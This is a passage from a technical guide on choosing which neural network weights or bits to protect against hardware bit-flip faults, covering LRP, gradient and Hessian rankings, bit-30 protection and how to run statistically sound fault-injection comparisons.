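The researchers then used the scores in larger networks. In one test, they removed 20% of the neurons from a small residual network trained on CIFAR-10, without retraining it. They used one score to decide how many neurons to remove from each layer and another to choose which ones. Averaged over the ten ways of deciding how many to remove from each layer, accuracy was 30% when they chose neurons by magnitude, 61% with weight times gradient and 77% with guided integrated gradients.

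Integrated gradients add up the gradient at several points as the weights shrink towards zero. This takes more computation than a single gradient, but it suits deletion better because it measures the effect of shrinking the weights all the way to zero rather than only slightly. It could be a strong alternative to LRP when faults delete weights, although this test covered neurons, not individual weights.

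The researchers also ran ResNet-50 with random bit errors in its weights and activations. To catch the errors, they computed the most important layers twice and compared the results. Computing 17 of the 52 layers twice was enough to keep the loss of accuracy within 1%. Weight times gradient was among the better scores for choosing layers, while the gradient alone did worst. The researchers suggest that bit errors are too large for a gradient to predict their effect.

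That order differs from the result for the plain networks, where the two scores tied, so a layer ranking needs to be tested with the faults it is meant to protect against. Also, repeating a computation helps only if the error is temporary. If a bit has flipped in the stored weight, both computations use the same wrong value and give the same output.

### Ranking single bits

Errors in most bits of a critical weight may be harmless, so protecting the whole weight can waste memory. In *FKeras*, Weng, Meza and colleagues (2024) rank individual bits instead. They tested the three versions of the CERN encoder and a small image network trained on CIFAR-10, all of which store weights in eight bits or fewer.

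Their main score uses the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves. The full table has a row and a column for every weight, which is too large to store for a big network. The program therefore finds only the $k$ directions in which the loss curves most, and computes

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i (v_i \cdot \theta)\, v_i$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of all the weights, $v_i$ is one of these directions and $\lambda_i$ is the curvature along it. Each weight's score is its entry in $s$. The computing time grows only linearly with the number of weights.

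The program ranks bits by listing the top bit of every weight in order of score, then the second bit of every weight, and so on. The researchers built a second ranking in the same way from gradients. They compared both rankings with the damage measured by flipping every bit of each network, one at a time. The comparison did not include magnitude or LRP.

#### How much the bit position explains

In the medium CERN network, flips of the top bit caused 71% of the measured error. This is close to the 75% that the formula for squared error in a neuron's sum predicts for six-bit integers.

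Suppose the designers can increase the memory for weights by a third. They can triplicate the top bit of every weight, which prevents 71% of the measured error from single bit flips, or triplicate all six bits of the top-ranked sixth of the weights. The second option would do equally well only if that sixth caused 71% of the error.

A bit's position also gives most of the ranking. Listing the top bits first, with the weights left in their stored order, gave a rank correlation of 0.57 with measured damage across all the bits of the medium network. Using gradients raised the correlation to 0.60, and using the Hessian raised it to 0.61.

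The scores matter more for choosing between weights at the same bit position. The next table gives the rank correlations for top bits only.

| Network | Storage order | Gradient | Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN, small | −0.20 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| CERN, medium | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| CERN, large | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

(For the Hessian and the medium network, Weng and colleagues also give a correlation of 0.51 in another chart.)

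The Hessian was the best of the three in every network, but only slightly better than the gradient. In the CIFAR-10 network, storage order did almost as well as the Hessian. Storage order reflects sensitivity only through each weight's place in the network, so a weight's layer probably explains much of the damage there too.

The Hessian score may not be ideal for these formats because it multiplies the curvature by the weights, as LRP multiplies the gradient by the weight. Flipping a given bit of an integer weight changes it by the same amount whatever the weight's value, so a score based only on curvature could work better.

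A ranking that correlates well with sensitivity can still place some of the most sensitive bits too low. An engineer using the Hessian would have to take about the top 18% of the ranking to include all of the most sensitive 1% of bits in the medium network.

#### Many flips in a protected network

Weng and colleagues also tested whether a list based on single flips works when many bits flip. They expect one flip every 15 seconds in each CERN chip, which reloads its weights every four hours, so 960 bits could flip between reloads. They ran 14,000 trials with 960 random flips in the medium network.

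Flipping a single bit increased the error for 63.5% of this network's bits. Protecting all of those bits prevented every error in the trials with many flips, so flipping several of the remaining bits together was also harmless. Without any protection, 13.4% of the trials produced no additional error. Triplicating the 63.5% adds 127% to the weight memory, compared with 200% for triplicating every bit.

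The test counts a bit as sensitive if flipping it increases the average error at all, so a designer who can tolerate slightly more error could protect fewer bits. But a list of scattered bits, unlike a choice of bit positions, may not remain valid after retraining. This is a practical disadvantage in hardware because the CERN chip can load new weights, but any triplication wired into its circuits is fixed.

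#### When a lower bit does more damage

Flipping a higher bit changes the weight more, but it doesn't always do more damage. Weng, Meza and colleagues (2025) explain in a talk about *PrioriFI*, a newer tool, that later operations such as ReLU can hide a large error.

When a neuron uses ReLU, a smaller change to a weight can change the activation more. Suppose an 8-bit weight is stored as 30, its input is 1 and its neuron's sum is 20. Flipping the top bit subtracts 128, which makes the sum −108. ReLU turns this into zero, so the activation falls by 20. Flipping the next bit instead adds 64, and the activation rises by 64, more than three times as large a change.

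Such exceptions are common. Weng and colleagues score each network on a scale where 1 means higher bits are always more sensitive and 0 means exceptions are as frequent as cases that follow the rule. Their three networks scored between 0.25 and 0.40. In the earlier study, a search that assumed higher bits are always at least as sensitive missed 676 of the 8,080 sensitive bits in the medium CERN network.

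PrioriFI starts with the Hessian ranking, then uses the result of each injected fault to decide which bit to flip next. In tests, it found half of the sensitive bits faster than flipping bits at random did.

| Network | Hessian ranking | PrioriFI |
|---|---|---|
| CERN, large | 22.7 times | 37.5 times |
| SmartPixel | 4.2 times | 6.0 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.0 times | 6.7 times |

PrioriFI was faster than the Hessian ranking on two networks and slightly slower on the third. In the earlier study, 6.55% of the large CERN network's bits were sensitive, so even a perfect ranking could find half of them only about 15 times faster than flipping bits at random. The reported speedups must therefore be based on a stricter definition of sensitivity, or on a different measure such as total damage.

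PrioriFI's main benefit for protection is that it tests bits instead of relying only on a score. An engineer can inject faults for as long as time allows and then protect the bits where faults did the most damage. These tests can cover most of the important bits in a network with a few thousand weights, but in one the size of VGG-16 the engineer would still need a score to narrow the search.

### Protecting the same bit in every weight

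When weights are 32-bit floating-point numbers, an engineer can skip the ranking and protect bit 30 in all of them. Storing three copies of that bit adds two bits to each weight, which increases weight memory by 6.25%, or about 35 MB for VGG-16. The device doesn't need a record of which weights are protected, and the engineer doesn't need a calibration set or a new ranking after retraining.

The same 35 MB could hold two extra copies and a 32-bit index for each of only about 2% of VGG-16's weights, while roughly 40% of the weights are vulnerable to a flip of bit 30.

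In the language models that Galil and colleagues tested, the damage from a bit flip could depend heavily on the bit's position. Qwen3-30B-A3B solved 78% of the problems before any flips and 70% after 27 random sign flips in its first five blocks. In another run, one random flip of a top exponent bit reduced its accuracy to 6%.

The results from Aspis suggest the same thing. About 6.25% of random two-bit faults include bit 30, and between 2.0% and 5.3% of the random faults were critical, so bit 30 could account for nearly all of the critical faults. If so, protecting bit 30 would prevent far more critical faults than protecting the top 1% of weights did. Schmedding and colleagues did not test this, but they could with their fault-injection setup.

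#### Protection without copies

Protecting bit 30 may not require any extra memory. The bit is 0 in every weight smaller than 2 in absolute value. If all the weights are that small, the device can set the bit to 0 whenever it reads a weight, which corrects any flip in that bit.

Schmedding and colleagues report that the largest convolution weights in the ImageNet versions of VGG-19, Inception v3 and ResNet-50 are 1.14, 1.27 and 0.99. These are all below 2, so this method would work for every convolution weight in those three networks. An engineer would also have to check the other layers, and check again after merging batch normalization into the convolutions, because merging can make some weights larger. The engineer could store the few weights of 2 or more separately or leave out the layers that contain them.

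Clearing or triplicating bit 30 leaves the other 31 bits unprotected. Flips in bits 25 and 26 can still enlarge a weight, and sign flips in large weights in early layers can do serious damage. An engineer could use magnitude or a Taylor score to choose which weights get extra protection against these faults. To justify using LRP instead, the engineer would have to show that it reduces the damage that remains after bit 30 is protected.

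#### Smaller number formats

Protecting one bit position takes proportionally more memory when each weight has fewer bits. Triplicating one bit adds 12.5% to the memory for 16-bit weights and 25% for 8-bit weights. In an 8-bit integer, the top bit carries the sign, so the device can't set it to a fixed value. Ranger is also less useful with small integer formats, because they already limit how large an activation can become.

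Ranking is therefore more attractive for 8-bit weights, but recording which weights were chosen takes memory. Triplicating the top bit in a tenth of the weights adds 2.5%, and a mask with one bit per weight adds another 12.5%, for a total of 15%. Protecting half the weights this way would add 25%, as much as protecting the top bit in all of them, which needs no mask. The engineer could save most of the memory for the mask by selecting whole channels or layers, which can be recorded in a short list.

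## Running a fair comparison on your own network

A ranking method that works on one network may fail on another. After injecting faults into LeNet and the object detector YOLO, Ruospo and colleagues concluded that engineers have to analyze each network separately, and that even updating the weights could change the result. An engineer deciding whether to use LRP therefore has to test it on the network the device will run. Reviewers can use the same procedure to check a published comparison.

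### Fix the fault before ranking

The engineer should first write down the number format, which bits can flip, the bit error rate and how long faults accumulate before the device reloads its weights. They should also write down the memory budget and the largest acceptable loss of accuracy. An engineer who settles these after seeing results can easily end up with conditions that favour one ranking.

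A fair comparison also uses the same mix of bit positions for every ranking. When Colucci and colleagues injected faults into the weights of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the share of harmful faults fell more when they changed how they chose the bit than when they chose the weights at random. If the bit positions differ between two rankings, the difference in results may come from the bits instead of the weights.

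### Compute the scores on the same images

The comparison needs three separate sets of images. The engineer computes the scores on the calibration set, uses a second set to choose settings such as the LRP rules, and keeps the third for the final test. Trying ten versions of LRP on the test images and reporting the best would give LRP an unfair advantage. The engineer should also try as many versions of magnitude ranking as of LRP, such as ranking all the network's weights together or ranking each layer separately.

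The scores to compare are magnitude, gradient, weight times gradient and LRP. Magnitude needs no images, but the other three should use the same calibration images, start from the same class score and take absolute values for each image. LRP's basic rule and weight times gradient should then give the same ranking in a ReLU network, so comparing them also checks the software. The other LRP rules are worth using only if they do better than that ranking.

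The test set should include images that the network classifies with both high and low confidence. Ahmadilivani and colleagues found that an image's sensitivity to faults was strongly correlated with the network's confidence, and that small random sets of images can greatly underestimate the failure rates of large image transformers.

### Random selection within the same layers

Random selection from the whole network is a necessary control, but it is easy to beat because it picks fewer weights from small, possibly sensitive layers than a global LRP ranking does. A layer-matched control removes this difference. The program counts how many weights LRP chose in each layer and draws the same number at random from that layer.

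Suppose a set of faults lowers accuracy by 20 points without protection, by 19.8 with random selection, by 14 with the layer-matched control and by 12 with LRP. LRP's advantage over random selection is 7.8 points, of which 5.8 come from choosing the right layers and 2 from choosing the right weights within them.

In *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, Su, Chen and colleagues (2020) examined three methods that prune a network and then train it from its initial weights. Keeping the same number of weights in each layer but choosing them at random did not reduce the final accuracy. They then used a simple formula to set the number for each layer, and again chose the weights at random. A ResNet-32 pruned this way, with 90% of its weights removed, reached 92.97% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.61% to 92.81% for the three methods.

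Which weights are pruned within a layer seems to matter more once a network is trained. According to *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (2020), shuffling that selection within each layer starts to hurt magnitude pruning after training at much lower pruning rates than it does methods applied before training. LRP may therefore do better than the layer-matched control, but the engineer has to test this.

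Two more controls take little extra work:

- Choose the largest weights in each layer, using LRP's number for that layer. If this does as well as LRP, then LRP helped only to divide the budget between layers.
- Compute LRP on images with shuffled pixels and random labels. Su and colleagues used such images to show that the three pruning methods had learned almost nothing from the data. If the resulting list protects the network as well as the original does, the calibration images added nothing.

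#### How many random draws to use

A single random draw can be misleading. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) repeated a layer-matched control with eight more draws in several language models, selecting attention heads (the units that let a model relate one word to another) instead of weights. The results had a standard deviation of only 0.40 percentage points in OLMo 1B, but differences between draws dominated the result in Pythia 1B.

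*What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) ranks each chosen set of heads against 20 randomly drawn, layer-matched sets. A choice no better than random would still beat all 20 about 5% of the time (1 in 21). With 250 random sets, it would beat them all about 0.4% of the time.

The same study uses a stricter control that also matches heads by how much they attend to the image. For weights, the engineer could build a similar control by replacing each weight in LRP's selection with a random one of similar magnitude from the same layer. Comparing the two selections would show whether LRP does more than pick large weights in sensitive layers.

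### Test harm and protection separately

The first test measures how much harm faults do in the top weights of each ranking. The program injects single faults into those weights, with no protection in place, and records the loss of accuracy. It does the same for a random sample of the remaining weights.

The second test measures how much protection helps when faults can occur anywhere:

1. Draw a random pattern of flips across the whole network.
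2. Measure the accuracy of the unprotected network with these flips.
3. For each ranking, repair the flips that its protection would correct, and measure the accuracy again. Flip bits in the copies and location records at the same rate, since they are in memory too.
4. Record how much accuracy each ranking restored.
5. Repeat with new patterns.

Using the same patterns for every ranking prevents one from winning because it happened to face milder faults.

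The comparison needs many error patterns because most of them don't help compare the rankings. ResNet-20, a small image classifier, has 268,346 weights. If the device stores them as 8-bit integers and the bit error rate is 10⁻⁵, a pattern has about 21 flips. Protecting 1% of the weights covers 2,683 of them, and about 81% of patterns have no flips in those weights. Protection doesn't change the network's weights in those patterns, so the program can skip the extra accuracy measurements. But the result of a test with 20 patterns would depend on only about four.

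### How many faults to inject

Statistical fault injection estimates a failure rate from a random sample of faults. Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues, in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, calculate the sample size with a standard formula:

$$n = \frac{N}{1 + e^2\,\dfrac{N-1}{t^2\,p(1-p)}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of possible faults, $e$ is the margin of error and $p$ is the expected share of critical faults. The value of $t$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence and 2.58 for 99%. If $p$ is unknown, 0.5 is the safest choice because it gives the largest sample.

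In their 32-bit ResNet-20, each bit can be stuck at 0 or at 1, so there are 268,346 × 32 × 2 = 17,174,144 possible faults. For a margin of one percentage point at 99% confidence, $t^2 p(1-p)$ is 1.6641 and $e^2(N-1)$ is 1,717.4. The sample size is

$$n = \frac{17{,}174{,}144}{1 + 1{,}717.4/1.6641} \approx 16{,}625$$

Counting bit flips instead halves the number of possible faults but reduces the sample only to 16,609. The sample would not exceed 16,641 even for an enormous network.

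Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues also injected all 17 million faults, which took about 37 days. At that speed, 16,625 faults take about 52 minutes.

#### A sample for each set of weights

This sample gives a reliable failure rate for the whole network, but not for individual layers. Only 27 of the 16,625 faults fall in ResNet-20's first layer, where the margin of error could be as large as 25 percentage points. Reducing that margin to one point would take 10,389 faults in that layer alone.

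Only about 166 of the 16,625 faults sampled across the whole network would fall in a ranking's top 1% of weights, so the engineer should draw a separate sample from each ranking's top set. The top 1% contains 2,683 weights with 85,856 possible single-bit flips, and the formula gives a sample of about 13,940.

*A Fast Reliability Analysis of Image Segmentation Neural Networks* (Gavarini, Ruospo and Sanchez, 2023) reports that a badly designed sample of faults missed some of the critical parts of U-Net, a network that labels every pixel of an image. A properly designed sample measured every layer and bit position to within one point at 99% confidence, using only 0.07% of the possible faults.

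#### Rare failures

The margin of error has to be small compared with the failure rate. As Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues point out in *An Effective Iterative Statistical Fault Injection Methodology for Deep Neural Networks*, an estimate of 0.16% with a margin of five percentage points means only that the true rate is between 0% and 5.16%.

Some methods inject faults in rounds and use each round's results to plan the next. In one run on ResNet-20, the first 670 faults gave an estimated failure rate of 1.32%, with a margin of error of 1.14 percentage points. Another 206 faults changed the estimate to 1.28% and reduced the margin to 0.98 points, so the run met its one-point target with 876 faults instead of 16,625. Testing every fault gave a true rate of 1.16%.

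That margin would still be too wide to separate a ranking whose top weights fail 1% of the time from one whose top weights fail 2%. For a margin of 0.1 points, the method needed about 70,000 faults on average, while the formula with $p$ = 0.5 required 1.5 million.

#### Average losses and worst cases

The formula applies to yes-or-no results, such as whether a fault is critical. For an average accuracy difference, the margin of error is $t\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation across fault patterns. If the difference between two rankings has a standard deviation of 10 points, you need about 666 patterns to estimate its average to within one point at 99% confidence.

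An average can hide rare but severe drops in accuracy. A mean loss of one point could come from every pattern lowering accuracy by one point, or from one pattern in 50 lowering it by 50 points while the rest have no effect. The results should therefore include the share of patterns that push accuracy below an agreed minimum, with a confidence interval, and the accuracy in the worst 1% of patterns. If one pattern in 100 causes a collapse, the test needs 299 patterns for a 95% chance of including at least one that does.

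### Score each ranking against measured damage

The first test also shows how closely a ranking matches measured damage. Colucci and colleagues define precision as the share of selected faults that are critical, for example because they lower accuracy by at least 5%. For a ranking, precision among the top $k$ is the share of its top $k$ weights that are also among the $k$ most damaging.

Rank correlation compares the whole order. With $m$ weights and no ties, it is

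$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a weight's two ranks. It is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. If weights tie, each gets the average of the tied ranks, and $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks.

The next table applies this to the six weights of the small network, using the size of the change in output as the damage.

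| Score | Deleting the weight | Adding 4 to the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | −0.69 | −0.97 |
| Gradient | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Relevance | 0.96 | 0.64 |

Relevance gives the best order for deletion, and the gradient for a fixed shift. When the fault adds 4, precision among the top three is 3 out of 3 for the gradient, 2 out of 3 for relevance, and at most 1 out of 3 for magnitude, depending on how the program breaks a tie.

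Rank correlation gives the many harmless weights as much influence as the few harmful ones, so a high value doesn't guarantee that the top 1% contains the most harmful weights. Precision doesn't account for how much damage each weight does, so it is useful to report the share of total damage in the top $k$ as well. When the fault adds 4, the top three weights account for 81% of the total damage when ranked by gradient, 71% by relevance and at most 24% by magnitude.

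A large network has too many weights to test them all, so the engineer can estimate rank correlation from a random sample. Loss is a better measure of damage than accuracy, because many weights will tie on accuracy.

### What protecting 1% can achieve

If faults are spread evenly, protecting 1% of the weights prevents only about 1% of them, so the benefit depends on how much of the damage those faults would have caused. The next table assumes that faults lower an unprotected network's accuracy by 20 points and that this drop is the sum of the faults' individual effects.

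| Share of expected damage in the protected weights | Average harm per fault, compared with the other weights | Accuracy loss after protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (typical random selection) | The same | 19.8 points |
| 5% | 5 times | 19.0 points |
| 50% | 99 times | 10.0 points |
| 95% | 1,881 times | 1.0 point |

A ranking can therefore be much better than random selection and still be of little use. In the 5% case, the ranking finds weights five times as harmful as the others but saves only one point of accuracy.

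The first test provides the numbers to estimate this share. If $k$ is the fraction of weights protected, and $d_{in}$ and $d_{out}$ are the average damage from a fault inside and outside the protected set, the share is

$$s = \frac{k\,d_{in}}{k\,d_{in} + (1-k)\,d_{out}}$$

Suppose a fault in the top 1% of weights lowers accuracy by 0.5 points on average, and a fault elsewhere lowers it by 0.01 points. Faults in the top weights are 50 times as harmful, but they account for only 34% of the expected accuracy loss.

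The second test shows whether the estimate holds when many faults occur together. If protection helps much less than expected, the remaining faults may ruin the network on their own.

### Give every method the same memory

Comparing methods at the same number of protected weights is fair only if they all use the same amount of memory per protected weight. With 32-bit weights, storing two extra copies and a 32-bit index for each of the top 1% of weights adds 3% to the model's memory. A method that protects whole layers stores a short list of layers instead of an index for each weight, so it can protect almost 1.5% of the weights with the same extra memory.

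The comparison should also include an option that needs no ranking. For 32-bit weights, this could be protecting bit 30 in every weight, with each ranking given the same 6.25% of extra memory. The engineer should test several amounts of extra memory, because the best ranking for a small amount may not be the best for a larger one.

### Warning signs in a published comparison

- The faults strike only weights that one method protects. A paper should report how many flips each method repaired. If the faults are random and every method protects the same number of weights, these counts should be nearly equal.
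- The faults affect only one bit position. The result may then not hold for other bits or number formats.
- The comparison has no gradient baseline, a gap in the study by Soroush and colleagues.
- The researchers computed the scores on the test images. Computing them again on other images would show how much this matters.
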